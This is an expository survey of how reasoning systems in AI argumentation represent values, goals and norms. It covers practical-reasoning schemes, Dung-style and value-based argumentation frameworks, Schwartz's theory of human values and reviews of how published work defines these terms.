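# How reasoning systems define values, goals and norms

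## What values, goals and norms do in a reasoning system

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence in which programs reach conclusions by weighing arguments against counter-arguments to determine which are acceptable. The basic theory deals with claims about what is true. Practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do, also needs grounds for preferring one action to another, and a program can lack these even when it has every relevant fact. The same need arises in multi-agent systems, where programs act independently and affect one another, when one program has to justify its choice to the rest.

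A goal is a condition of the world that an agent tries to bring about, keep, end or avoid, such as being in Paris for a conference. A value is something an agent or a society cares about and appeals to in judging actions or outcomes, such as safety, comfort or equality. A norm is a rule or convention that says what agents in a group may, must or must not do. These are only working definitions. Morgan and Wyner reviewed 57 articles in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* and found that authors often use "value" without defining it.

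### From the practical syllogism to a scheme with values

Treatments of practical reasoning usually start from the practical syllogism, which goes back to Aristotle. In a standard modern version, from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, a traveller has to be in London at 4.15. The 2.30 train would get them there on time, so they decide to take it. One premise gives a goal, the other gives an action sufficient to achieve it, and the conclusion is to take that action.

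A person can accept both premises of this argument and reject its conclusion without contradiction, so it is not a deduction, although it looks like one. *Computational Representation of Practical Argument* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2006) gives three grounds for rejecting the conclusion. First, there may be another way to get to London. Second, catching the train rules out other uses of the afternoon, one of which may be worth more. Third, the journey has consequences besides arrival, and some may be bad enough to make the traveller stay at home.

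One repair is to write the missing considerations into the premises: I want, all things considered, to achieve E; the best way to do that, all things considered, is M; so I will do M. The philosopher John Searle found a version of this unsatisfactory. Nobody has the time or information to consider all things. Worse, "best" presupposes a ranking of outcomes, and Searle argues that people mostly form that ranking by reasoning about what to do, so the reasoning can't start from it.

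The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton instead treated the syllogism as an argumentation scheme, a pattern of argument that creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion. The presumption lasts until somebody poses a critical question that has no satisfactory answer. In Walton's version, G is a goal for agent a, doing A is sufficient for a to carry out G, and therefore a ought to do A. The critical questions are whether there are other ways of realising G, whether A is possible, whether a has other goals to take into account, and whether A has other consequences. These questions cover all three objections to the syllogism, but Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009) point out in *Abstract Argumentation and Values* that the scheme still leaves out why G is a goal for the agent and how much G matters.

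Atkinson and her co-authors use a story to show the practical effects of this omission. The speaker is in Liverpool, and a friend in London is about to leave for Australia indefinitely. The 1.30 train arrives at 4.15, just in time. The speaker can defend catching it by mentioning a wish to be in London before 4.30, a wish to see the friend before he goes, or the demands of friendship. Each of these could fill the slot that Walton marks G, and each recommends the same train, but they support different alternatives. If the point is to be in London, the speaker can drive there. If the point is to see the friend, the speaker can say goodbye at Heathrow instead. If the point is friendship, a telephone call and an apology may be enough, but a program that has stored only "be in London by 4.30" cannot find that option.

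Atkinson and colleagues therefore split Walton's goal into parts. Their scheme has five elements: in circumstances R, the agent should do action A, because A leads to a new situation S, S realises goal G, and reaching G promotes value V. S is the whole situation after the action, G is the part of S that the agent acts to bring about, and V is why the agent wants G. Promoting a value means serving it, and demoting it means setting it back.

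Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *States, Goals and Values*, distinguish values, goals and the conditions that satisfy goals, using the example of a customer who walks into a bar on a hot day. Asked what they want, the customer could say to be happier, to slake their thirst, or to have a pint of lager. Happiness is the value, which the customer wants almost all the time and does other things to achieve. Slaking the thirst is the goal, which is specific to this afternoon. Having the lager is one condition that would satisfy the goal, chosen over having water or juice. The customer has reason to order a lager because it will end the thirst and so add to their happiness. The same goal can serve a different value. For someone in a more extreme situation, ending thirst serves survival, and water is probably the better order. Someone else might drink lager without being thirsty, for pleasure or to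 get drunk.

The finer scheme has more critical questions, seventeen in the later version. Eight concern how the reasoner has set up the problem, for instance whether the action is possible, whether the goal realises the value, and whether the value is legitimate. Two concern current facts, namely whether the circumstances are as the reasoner believes and whether any other agent will do its part. The remaining seven concern the choice itself. One of these applies to a customer who has to drive home, since the lager has a side effect that demotes safety.

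Current AI systems produce arguments of this kind. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) classified the moral reasoning of eight AI models using Walton's schemes. Value-based practical reasoning was the most common scheme, making up roughly 72% of the classifications of the models' reasoning traces and 67% of those of their justifications. The models were responding to moral dilemmas, which naturally call for weighing actions against values, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the pattern occurs elsewhere.

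### Arguments that attack one another

Critical questions generate counter-arguments, and a program then needs a rule for deciding which arguments to accept. The usual rule comes from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995), which defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a relation that records which arguments attack which. The content of the arguments does not affect which ones are accepted.

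Caminada (2008), in *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*, works through a small case. Ralph normally goes fishing on Sundays. On Mother's Day he visits his parents instead, but in the spring of a leap year they go on vacation. Suppose it is a Sunday, Mother's Day and a leap year. Then there are three arguments:

- A: Ralph goes fishing, because it is Sunday.
- B: Ralph does not go fishing, because it is Mother's Day and he visits his parents.
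- C: Ralph cannot visit his parents, because they are on vacation.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. An argument is "in" if all its attackers are "out", and "out" if at least one attacker is "in". C has no attackers, so C is in and B is out. B is A's only attacker, so A is in, and Ralph goes fishing.

Dung's own definitions give the same result using sets of arguments. A set is conflict-free if no member attacks another. A conflict-free set is admissible if it attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. In Ralph's case, the set containing only A is not admissible because it does not attack B, which attacks A. The set containing A and C is admissible, and it is the only preferred extension.

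It is harder to decide which arguments to accept when two attack each other. In a stock example, one argument concludes that Richard Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and the other concludes that he isn't, because he is a Republican. This framework has two preferred extensions, one for each argument. A more cautious rule accepts only the grounded extension, the smallest set that contains everything it defends, and so accepts neither argument. Atkinson and Bench-Capon observe in *Value-based Argumentation* that neither rule gives a reason for taking one side. That is tolerable for a question about Nixon's beliefs, since one can wait for better evidence. But someone who has to set a tax rate or book a ticket can't wait forever, and more evidence may not help.

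### Why agreement on the facts does not settle what to do

Bench-Capon and Atkinson use themselves as an example. Trevor and Katie have to get from Liverpool to Paris for a conference. Trevor wants to fly because it is quickest, and Katie wants to take the train because it is much more pleasant. Their arguments conflict, but neither can deny what the other says. If they take the train, Trevor's argument is still true, so the sensible summary is that they went by train because it is more pleasant, even though flying is quicker.

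Searle's notion of direction of fit explains why two people can want different futures without either making a mistake. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so someone who finds a mismatch should change the belief. Someone with an intention should instead act to make the world fit it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, a person who intends to go shopping on Wednesday and notices that they haven't yet done so goes shopping, rather than giving up the intention as if it were a false belief. Philosophers still argue over how to spell out the metaphor, but its use in argumentation needs only this rough contrast. There is one actual world with one history, so a factual dispute has a right answer, and letting one's values decide it would be wishful thinking. But there are many possible futures, and people's actions help determine which one comes about.

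Chaim Perelman had reached a similar view by thinking about legal disputes. People who disagree over a decision, Perelman wrote, need not have made "some error of logic or calculation". They may differ over which rule applies, which ends to consider, what meaning to give to values, and how to characterise the facts. Whether an argument succeeds therefore depends partly on its audience, the people the speaker is addressing. In a debate over income tax, for example, one side may argue for a higher rate because it will reduce inequality, and the other for a lower rate because it will promote enterprise and raise everyone's income in absolute terms. The two sides can agree about what each change would do and still choose differently, because they weigh equality and enterprise differently.

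Evidence alone can't establish what should be done. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, illustrates this with the argument that advertisements can deceive, so they should not appear in children's programmes. Research can show whether removing the advertisements would reduce deception and harm, but the conclusion also needs a premise about what matters, which research on advertising can't supply.

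Most of the formal work represents an audience by its ranking of values. In a value-based argumentation framework, an attack fails if the audience ranks the value behind the attacked argument above the value behind the attacking one. Facts still constrain the outcome. For example, Katie can't take a train during a rail strike, however much she values comfort.

### States, actions and agents

Researchers use a transition system to represent what actions do, because an argumentation framework does not include this. A transition system models the world as a set of states and the actions that lead from one state to another. The version common in this literature, the action-based alternating transition system, has a finite set of states with one initial state, a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a rule specifying the states in which each action is possible. A function τ takes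 a state and a joint action (one action from every agent) and returns the next state. Another function lists the propositions that hold in each state.

The Paris trip needs only two states. Both travellers are in Liverpool in q₀ and in Paris in q₁. Each can take the train or the plane, so there are four joint actions, all of which lead from q₀ to q₁. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add a set of values and a function δ, which marks each value as promoted (+), demoted (−) or unaffected (=) by the move from one state to another. A traveller gains comfort by taking the train and speed by flying. In the formal version of the scheme, an agent has an argument for its part in joint action j if τ(q₀, j) = q₁, some proposition changes its truth value between q₀ and q₁, and δ(q₀, q₁, v) = + for some value v.

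All four joint actions connect the same two states, so a function that takes only the pair of states as input can't represent that flying promotes speed and the train doesn't. *States, goals and values*, the later version of the paper, allows a value to attach to an action. This suits the case, but it calls for a function that takes the action as an input too. The alternative is to describe the states more finely, so that arriving early and arriving rested count as different states. Either way, the value attaches to the change rather than to the resulting state, so having $100 promotes wealth only for someone who had less before.

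While a transition system describes the world in which an agent acts, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model describes the agent itself. The model grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of people as planners. Rao and Georgeff (1995) brought together its theory and applications, including an air-traffic management system then being tested at Sydney airport. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes beliefs as what the agent knows about the world, desires as what it wants, and intentions as what it actually pursues. The agent works out which goals it can currently pursue, filters the options, typically by scoring them with a utility function, and commits to the best. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) applies these categories to agents built on generative models, with world state and memory as beliefs, goals and constraints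 as desires, and active plans and tool calls as intentions. Atkinson and colleagues objected that the designers of older systems fixed both the library of plans and the utility function in advance, so the agent could consider only what somebody had already thought of. A generative model can draft new plans, which weakens the objection to a fixed library but leaves the question of where the agent's desires come from. Atkinson and Bench-Capon would give the agent lasting, ranked values and derive from them what it wants in each situation. For example, an agent that values happiness might want a lager on a hot day.

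Norms become relevant when there are several agents. They guide behaviour, secure cooperation and resolve conflicts, according to *Norm mining, identification, and detection* (Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues, 2026). Suppose Trevor and Katie's university forbids staff to fly where a train is available. The rule removes Trevor's preferred option, however highly he ranks speed, and the university can apply it without knowing his ranking. But someone presumably adopted the rule to serve a value, perhaps care for the climate. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) notes that values often work indirectly like this, by shaping the routines and norms that people then follow without further deliberation.

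### What a value is, and when an action serves one

Two problems recur in this work and are easy to confuse. The first is to say what object in the program represents a value and what the program can do with that object. Even a single group of authors has given more than one answer. Atkinson and colleagues define values as functions on goals. Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe them as social or personal goods that are desirable in themselves, and attach them to arguments and to transitions.

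The other problem is deciding when an action serves a particular value. Bench-Capon and Atkinson recall that in the 1980s British Conservatives defended large tax cuts for high earners on the ground that fairness meant letting people keep more of what they earned. An opponent could say that fairness requires narrower gaps in income, and so higher taxes on the same people. Both might rank fairness first and use the same transition system, yet one would label the tax cut + for fairness and the other would label it −. The function δ allows either label. Perelman's list includes this kind of dispute, over the meaning to be given to values, but a ranking of values does not represent it.

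*States, goals and values* lets agents disagree over what counts as a value, what counts as promoting it, or both. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) adopts values because they are abstract, so a small set of them covers a wide range of situations. That abstraction also makes values difficult to apply. "Fairness", for example, can apply to taxes, queues and hospital beds because the word alone doesn't specify what would be fair in any of them. The paper's program must therefore establish, for each proposition and each agent, whether the proposition promotes or violates a value strongly enough to count as a moral reason.

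Deciding how to measure a value doesn't settle how a reasoning system should represent it, and vice versa. A finance ministry and its critics might agree to measure equality by the ratio of the highest incomes to the lowest. The system's programmers would still have to decide whether to represent equality as a label on arguments or as a score that the system can trade off against growth.

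## How published work defines the terms

Morgan and Wyner's review for the 2025 VALE workshop (Value Engineering in AI) was meant to find the definitions of "value" and "goal" most widely accepted by researchers on reasoning systems. It concentrates on systems whose designers build values in through logic or explicit optimisation, rather than systems that learn them from data.

Morgan and Wyner searched Web of Science, ScienceDirect and Scopus for papers that mentioned AI or multi-agent systems and contained the phrase "value-based reasoning" or "value-based argumentation". The papers also had to contain a word like "logic" or "norm" and a word like "action" or "persuasion". They also searched by hand through the papers from VALE and a workshop on computational machine ethics. This gave 399 candidates, though some papers may be counted twice because the databases overlap. They kept open-access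 papers in English, published since 2000, whose titles and abstracts looked relevant. This left 37 of the 361 database results and 20 of the 38 workshop papers, for a total of 57.

For each paper, they filled in a form with nine entries, including the paper's definitions of value, goal and norm, how it linked values to goals, whether it ranked values, which examples it used, and its limitations. They then compared the forms and looked for common themes.

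### What the papers mean by value, goal and norm

Many authors never define "value". Some assume the word is understood, while others present an abstract framework and leave the choice of values to whoever applies it. Morgan and Wyner think these papers use "value" to stand for a preference and imply that the preference is moral.

Morgan and Wyner find that authors who define "value" generally agree on "abstract principles that guide behaviour". This definition is very loose. It covers "keep your promises", which most people would call a norm. Some authors are more specific and treat values as standards for comparing states of the world, which can meet those standards to different degrees. Others follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as broad motivational goals that hold across situations.

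The review doesn't report how many papers define the term, so the size of the consensus is hard to judge. Morgan and Wyner cite fifteen papers for the whole account: two for the consensus wording, eight for values as standards and five for Schwartz's definition. Tomasz Zurek co-wrote four of the eight papers on values as standards, and all five that follow Schwartz came from VALE.

When an author doesn't define a term, the program is often the best evidence of what the author means by it. Most of the papers represent values as objects in a set, and the program can attach these objects to arguments or to changes of state. About a dozen use functions that score a state or an action. Four don't represent values explicitly. One of these describes a program for allocating school places. Its designers wanted to improve educational equality, but the program doesn't represent equality. It checks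 conditions such as whether a pupil has passed a grade threshold or has a disability, and the designers expect applying these conditions to increase equality.

Authors define "goal" even less often. When they do, they usually mean a state of affairs that the agent wants to bring about, and a few distinguish types of goal. Morgan and Wyner worry mainly that some agents said to have goals may not represent them. They discuss a farmer who has to get a dog, a chicken and some seeds across a river. The farmer can choose each crossing by asking which values it promotes, and may get everything across without ever representing that as a goal. An agent that does represent the goal can plan for it and accept a step that looks bad in isolation, such as bringing the chicken back, which the puzzle requires.

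Definitions of "norm" vary too. Morgan and Wyner report a common view that norms mirror social conventions or legal concepts, which programmers express with logical operators for what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. They cite only one article for this view, by Bench-Capon and Modgil. None of the review's five research questions covers the definition of a norm, so this is its least supported finding on the three terms.

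The review also finds the relation between values and preferences unclear. Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges. A program could record "having apples" as a value that outranks "having oranges". But if the person likes apples for their taste, taste is the value and the preference follows from it. A program that stores only the ranking of apples and oranges can't work out where the person would rank a pear.

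### How representative the reviews are

The search phrase, "value-based argumentation", is the name of a research programme that Bench-Capon started, so the search would miss papers on the same problem that use other words. Morgan and Wyner also excluded work on preference-based argumentation, where one argument can be stronger than another without any mention of values. Bench-Capon and Zurek each have eight papers in the sample, together about a quarter of it, and sixteen papers came from VALE. Wyner, one of the reviewers, co-wrote five. None of this is improper in a small field, and these are the people whose programs reason explicitly with values. But they read and cite one another, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the rest of AI uses the word "value".

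In an earlier review, Guerrero and colleagues examined which theories of value the designers of software agents rely on and which programming languages and tools they use. According to Morgan and Wyner, Guerrero and colleagues warn that designers who use only some of Schwartz's values may undermine his theory.

In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) review research on value alignment, the problem of getting autonomous systems to act in line with human values. They searched Scopus for computer science papers up to November 2023, which returned 734 results. After screening these and following up references, they analysed the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of 172 papers, and 85 of the papers in full. They found the definitions of value alignment "diverse and often shallow". Some authors take it to mean coordinating objective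 functions, the quantities that agents try to maximise. Others state a broad aim without saying how to reach it, and one group defines it through preferences among norms.

McKinlay and colleagues also name three papers that give no definition. They can't show how common this is, because their full-text screening favoured papers that tried to define value alignment. They were also studying "alignment" rather than "value", and two authors can disagree about the first while meaning the same thing by the second. Still, a search with different terms found the same complaint, so the vagueness is less likely to be peculiar to value-based argumentation. The reviews are not fully independent, though, because McKinlay, De Vos and one of Guerrero's co-authors all worked on a system that Morgan and Wyner single out for its use of Schwartz.

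### Schwartz's theory and its forerunner

Schwartz built on the work of Milton Rokeach, who in 1973 published a survey of 36 values in two lists of 18. Terminal values were end states worth reaching, such as a world at peace. Instrumental values were ways of behaving, such as being honest. Respondents ranked the values in each list by importance.

In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) listed terminal and instrumental values separately in a new survey but found no sign of the distinction in the answers. Rokeach had already accepted that people can treat any terminal value as a means to another. An instrumental value can also be an end, since someone who ranks "helpful" highly presumably sees helpfulness as worth having for its own sake. In one study, 166 Israeli teachers rated 16 values as both nouns and adjectives, and the wording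 made almost no difference. Schwartz therefore replaced "modes of behaviour" and "end states" with "goals" in the definition of values.

The full definition is that values are desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in someone's life. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a proposal from the planning of the European Social Survey, breaks the idea into six features:

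1. A value is a belief bound up with feeling. People who value independence get upset when something threatens it.
2. A value refers to a desirable goal, such as social equality.
3. A value applies across situations. Honesty matters at work, in sport and among friends, whereas a norm or an attitude usually concerns a particular action, object or situation.
4. A value serves as a standard for judging actions, policies, people and events.
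5. People hold some values to be more important than others, and these priorities form a system.
6. What guides action is the relative importance of all the values at stake.

Going to church, an example of the last feature, may serve the values of tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but conflict with hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Whether a person goes depends on how they weigh these values against each other, so knowing how much they value tradition is not enough to predict it. Schwartz (2022) adds that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions until an action sets one value against another.

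These features don't identify which values people hold. To identify them, Schwartz started from three things every society has to deal with: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. He derived ten values from these, each with its own central goal.

| Value | Central goal | Examples from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Creativity, freedom |
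| Universalism | Understanding and protecting all people and nature | Equality, social justice, protecting the environment |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one sees regularly | Helpful, honest, forgiving |
| Conformity | Holding back actions that would upset others or break social expectations | Politeness, obedient |
| Tradition | Respecting the customs of one's culture or religion | Humble, devout |
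| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Social order, national security |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Authority, wealth |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Ambitious, capable |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Enjoying life |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Daring, a varied life |

The rows follow Schwartz's circular arrangement of the values, which puts stimulation next to self-direction. Neighbouring values share a motivation. For example, power and achievement both concern social esteem, and hedonism and stimulation both involve pleasant arousal. Tradition and conformity share one wedge of the circle, with tradition on the outside. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Pursuing personal success often gets in the way of helping others, and devotion to inherited customs leaves less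 room for novelty.

Two oppositions summarise the circle: openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) against conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) against self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement. The boundaries between the ten values are drawn for convenience, because the underlying motivations blend into one another. Schwartz (2012) later divided the same continuum into 19 narrower values.

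### How Schwartz tested the circle

The 1994 paper reports results from 25,863 people in 97 samples and 44 countries, mostly schoolteachers and university students. They rated 56 specific values as guiding principles in their lives, from 7 (of supreme importance) down to 0 (not important) and −1 (opposed to my values). For each sample, Schwartz used a statistical method that places the 56 items on a flat map, with items close together if their ratings rise and fall together. If the theory is right, the items for each of the ten values should fill their own region, and the regions should come in the predicted order.

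The opposition between openness and conservation appeared in 96 of the 97 samples, and the opposition between self-enhancement and self-transcendence in 94. But all ten values had separate regions in only 29% of samples. In 84%, every value had either its own region or one it shared with a predicted neighbour, roughly as expected if the motivations are continuous. Ten samples matched the predicted order exactly, and the match was better in Western countries than in the Far East and South America. Schwartz concluded that the precise order of the ten values is not universal.

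Analysts had some freedom in drawing the regions. A region counted for a value if Schwartz had assigned at least 70% of its items to that value beforehand. Schwartz still rejected a possible eleventh value, spirituality, because it formed a distinct region in only 42% of samples, even under a relaxed criterion.

By the time of the proposal for the European Social Survey, Schwartz could report analyses of 210 samples from 67 countries, with 64,271 respondents. Teachers and students still made up most of the samples, and only 16 samples were representative of a country or region. Schwartz's figures are preferable to the others in these works. Morgan and Wyner, for example, give 16 countries, although the 1992 paper they cite has 20 in its title.

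### What gets lost in borrowing

Designers of reasoning systems have good reason to like this theory, since it supplies a short list of values with definitions and evidence from many countries, which is better than a list they made up. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* calls it a good starting point but grants that it may oversimplify human values and overstate how universal they are. Many systems, however, use a few of the labels without the circular structure that relates them. In Schwartz's theory, the meaning of a value depends partly on what it conflicts with. A program that includes "power" and "security" but omits universalism and benevolence, the values that oppose power, therefore loses most of the theory's account of power.

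A system can use all ten of Schwartz's values and still leave out the relations between them that the circle describes. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (Borenstein, Arora and colleagues, 2024) trains a classifier on text labelled with these values and applies it to 11,616 communities on the discussion site Reddit. The classifier gives each post ten independent probabilities, one per value, and a second model judges whether the post is for or against each value found. Nothing in this set-up makes a post that favours tradition less likely to favour stimulation. That is defensible for measurement, and perhaps even preferable, because researchers can then check whether the conflicts show up in what people write. But if an agent treats the ten values as unrelated when choosing an action, it will count conformity and tradition as two separate reasons for the action when they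 may be largely the same reason.

Morgan and Wyner name two research groups that use all ten values and the relations between them. Karanik and colleagues built a decision model on the structure of the value system. In Oliva-Felipe and colleagues' model of decisions about water consumption, the effect of each value depends on which related values are also present.

A companion to the Karanik paper, *On the relevance of value system structure for automated value-aligned decision-making* (2024), describes the mathematics. An ordinary weighted average gives each value a weight. This model uses a fuzzy measure μ, which gives a weight to every set of values, so the weight of a pair need not equal the sum of its members' weights. A formula called the discrete Choquet integral then combines the scores. If only two values are at stake and an action scores a on one and b on the other, with a at least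 as large as b, the result is

b + (a − b) × μ(the value with score a),

where the pair together has weight 1.

In an invented example, action X scores 0.8 on one value and 0.5 on the other, and action Y scores 0.62 on both. Y gets 0.62 whatever the weights. With a weight of 0.5 for each value alone, the formula is a plain average, so X gets 0.65 and the agent chooses X. If the values are benevolence and power, which the circle places in opposition, the designer might want an action to earn little credit for serving only one of them. With a weight of 0.3 for each alone, X gets 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.59, and the agent chooses Y. For neighbouring values like conformity and tradition, the designer might instead set each weight at 0.6, because either value already covers most of what the two cover together. X then gets 0.68.

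The paper illustrates the model on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or to exploit each other. This shows that the method works on a standard toy problem, but not that the weights are right, and Schwartz's data do not supply them. A fuzzy measure over ten values has 1,022 weights to set, one for every set of values except the empty set and the full set. Schwartz's circle can suggest a rule for setting them, but it comes from correlations between people's ratings. People who give tradition a high priority tend to give stimulation a low one, but a particular action, such as holding a village festival, might still serve both.

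The circle also doesn't specify which actions promote which values. In *On the Quest for an NLP-Driven Framework for Value-Based Decision-Making*, Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez (2025) use a neural network that takes a description of an action and ranks the values implicit in it. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* describes a case, similar to the dispute over fairness and tax cuts, that would be difficult for any such method. One person defends a polluting factory for the jobs it brings to the community, another opposes it for the harm it does there, and both appeal to self-transcendence. The paper concludes that Schwartz's values are usually too abstract to link directly to behaviour.

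The ten values are also coarse for some purposes. Equality, protecting the environment and a world at peace all fall under universalism, so a program that ranks the ten values cannot represent a dispute between someone who puts equality first and someone who puts the environment first.

Frameworks that borrow Schwartz's theory also tend to order values more strictly than he did. He used ratings instead of Rokeach's rankings partly because ratings let people give two values equal importance and don't force them to compare values they consider incommensurable. The survey evidence fits a partial ordering with ties better than a strict ranking. Many frameworks, however, need a ranking to decide which argument wins, and the claim that "values are ordered by importance" can look like psychological support for one.

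### When a value is itself a goal

Schwartz defines a value as a goal, which also conflicts with the view of Atkinson and her co-authors, who insist on separating goal G from value V.

Both ideas appear in *The Value of Values* (Atkinson and Wyner, 2013), a survey of value-based argumentation. It first describes values as social interests that an agent wishes to promote, with the French motto of liberty, equality and fraternity as the example. It then lists five features of values from Tom van der Weide's doctoral thesis. This list closely matches Schwartz's and calls values "abstract goals". The argumentation scheme appears a few pages later, with G and V in separate slots.

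The two accounts classify simple cases the same way but explain the difference between values and goals differently. Schwartz says that security is a value and thirst is not. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's example of the customer in the bar, quenching a thirst is a goal and happiness is the value it promotes. For Schwartz, a value is a broad goal rather than a narrow one. In the argumentation scheme, a goal (G) is part of a situation, which is either the case or not, and a value (V) is a reason for caring about it.

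A designer who takes Schwartz's definition literally could store a value as another condition to bring about. The traveller's reasons for catching the London train would then form a single chain of goals, from being in London to seeing the friend to keeping up the friendship. Planning may lose little, because a program with the whole chain could still find the telephone call as an alternative. Argument is more difficult, because an audience in these systems is a ranking of values, and the program needs a way to identify which goals in the chain to rank. Schwartz's definition offers little basis for this choice except breadth, and it does not specify how broad a goal must be to count as a value.

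## Values as labels on arguments and actions

In value-based argumentation, a value is an item on a list. The designer writes the list and attaches its items to arguments or, in a second version, to changes in the world. The formal definition does not otherwise specify what a value is, so the approach needs no rule for how broad a goal must be to count as one.

### When an attack succeeds

Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, defines a value-based argumentation framework by five components:

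- AR, a finite set of arguments
- attacks, a relation that records which arguments attack which (no argument attacks itself)
- V, a non-empty set of values
- val, a function that gives each argument one value from V
- P, the set of possible audiences, each of them an ordering of V

The first two elements, the arguments and the attack relation, form Dung's framework. The function val maps each argument A to the value that accepting A would promote or defend. Argument A defeats argument B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not prefer val(B) to val(A). An attack therefore always succeeds if the two arguments have the same value or if the audience has not ranked their values against each other.

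To find which arguments an audience accepts, a program deletes the attacks that fail for that audience and treats what remains as an ordinary framework. Suppose the audience ranks all the values, and no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value. Every cycle then includes an attack by an argument with the cycle's least preferred value on one with a more preferred value. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle. A framework without cycles has exactly one preferred extension, which the program finds by labelling arguments in or out, as in the case of Ralph's fishing trip. A stand-off like the one over Nixon's pacifism can therefore arise only between arguments with the same value, and Bench-Capon regards such a cycle in practical argument as a sign of flawed reasoning.

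### What every audience must accept

Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, subjectively acceptable if some audience does, and indefensible if none does. "Objectively" here means only that an audience would accept the argument however it ranked the listed values, not that the argument is morally true.

In one example, three arguments form a cycle in which A attacks B, B attacks C, and C attacks A. A and B are labelled with value 1, and C is labelled with value 2.

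| Ranking | Attack that fails | Attacks that succeed | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 1 above value 2 | C on A | A on B, B on C | A and C |
| Value 2 above value 1 | B on C | A on B, C on A | B and C |

In the first row, nothing defeats A, so A is in. A defeats B, which was C's only attacker, so C is in too. In the second row, B's attack on C fails, so C is in. C defeats A, which leaves B without a successful attacker, so B is in too. Every audience accepts C, but whether it accepts A or B depends on how it ranks the values. In Dung's framework, which does not use values, none of the three would be in.

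Bench-Capon proves this result in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* and extends it to longer cycles with two values. The proof divides a cycle into chains, which are runs of consecutive arguments with the same value. The odd-numbered arguments in a chain are objectively acceptable if the preceding chain has even length. In the example, C is objectively acceptable because it comes right after A and B, which form a chain of two. In a cycle of four arguments whose values alternate, every chain has length one and nothing is objectively acceptable. If the arguments that share a value are instead adjacent, two of the four are objectively acceptable and the other two are indefensible.

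One of the two assumptions behind C's position is that the audience ranks the values strictly. If an audience is indifferent between them, all three attacks succeed and it can accept none of the arguments. Objective acceptance does not cover people who give two values equal importance, as Schwartz's ratings allow.

The other assumption is that A and B share a label. If B carried a third value instead, an audience that ranked this value first would accept B, and B would defeat C. Bench-Capon notes that an attacked argument can be objectively acceptable only if there are fewer values than arguments. The definition doesn't specify whether to treat equality and environmental protection as one value, universalism, or as two. A designer who combines them may therefore get a conclusion that every audience has to accept, and lose it by listing them separately.

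### Life, property and facts

Bench-Capon's main example comes from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out, and takes some of hers. Jules Coleman's treatment of the case gives three arguments:

- A: Hal is justified, because people may use the property of others to save their own lives (life).
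- B: It is wrong to infringe someone's property rights (property). B attacks A.
- C: If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights (property). C attacks B.

Every audience accepts A and C, so Hal may take the insulin but must pay for it. George Christie did not want to insist on payment, and added argument D, which says that Hal could take the insulin even if he were too poor to pay, since nobody should die of poverty. D is labelled with the value of life, and it attacks C. An audience that ranks property above life still accepts C. For an audience that ranks life first, D defeats C, so B survives, but B's attack on A fails. Both audiences still think Hal was justified and disagree only about compensation. In Dung's framework, adding D would have made A indefensible, because D would defeat C, which protects A from B.

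Someone might also object that Hal put Carla's life at risk, an argument based on the value of life, and get the reply that she had plenty of insulin. Bench-Capon adds "fact" to the set of values and requires every audience to rank it first, so that no audience can dismiss this reply by ranking life above the facts. This works, but people do not pursue fact in the way they pursue liberty. It can be a value here only because V can contain anything. If the parties dispute how much insulin Carla had, two factual arguments with the same top-ranked value attack each other, and the framework again has more than one preferred extension. To persuade a determined opponent, an argument then has to survive whichever way the factual dispute is resolved.

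### The cost of checking every audience

Computing what one audience accepts is fast. Objective acceptance means acceptance by every audience, and k values have k! strict rankings. The ten values in Schwartz's original theory have 3,628,800 rankings, and the 19 in his later version have more than 10¹⁷. Dunne and Bench-Capon proved that deciding subjective acceptance is NP-complete and deciding objective acceptance is co-NP-complete. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case.

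A program can sometimes avoid listing the rankings by reasoning backwards from an argument. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider, 2011) gives an example with six arguments about a city development project. Arguments a and b concern sustainability, c and d economics, and e and f traffic. Argument b attacks a, d attacks b, a and c both attack d, f attacks c, and a also attacks e.

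Every audience accepts e. Its only attacker is a, so an audience that rejects e has to accept a. Because b attacks a and has the same value, an audience can accept a only if another argument defeats b. Only d can do that, and only if economics ranks above sustainability. But c defeats d unless f defeats c, which requires traffic to rank above economics. The only audience that accepts a therefore ranks traffic first and sustainability last, and for that audience a's attack on e fails.

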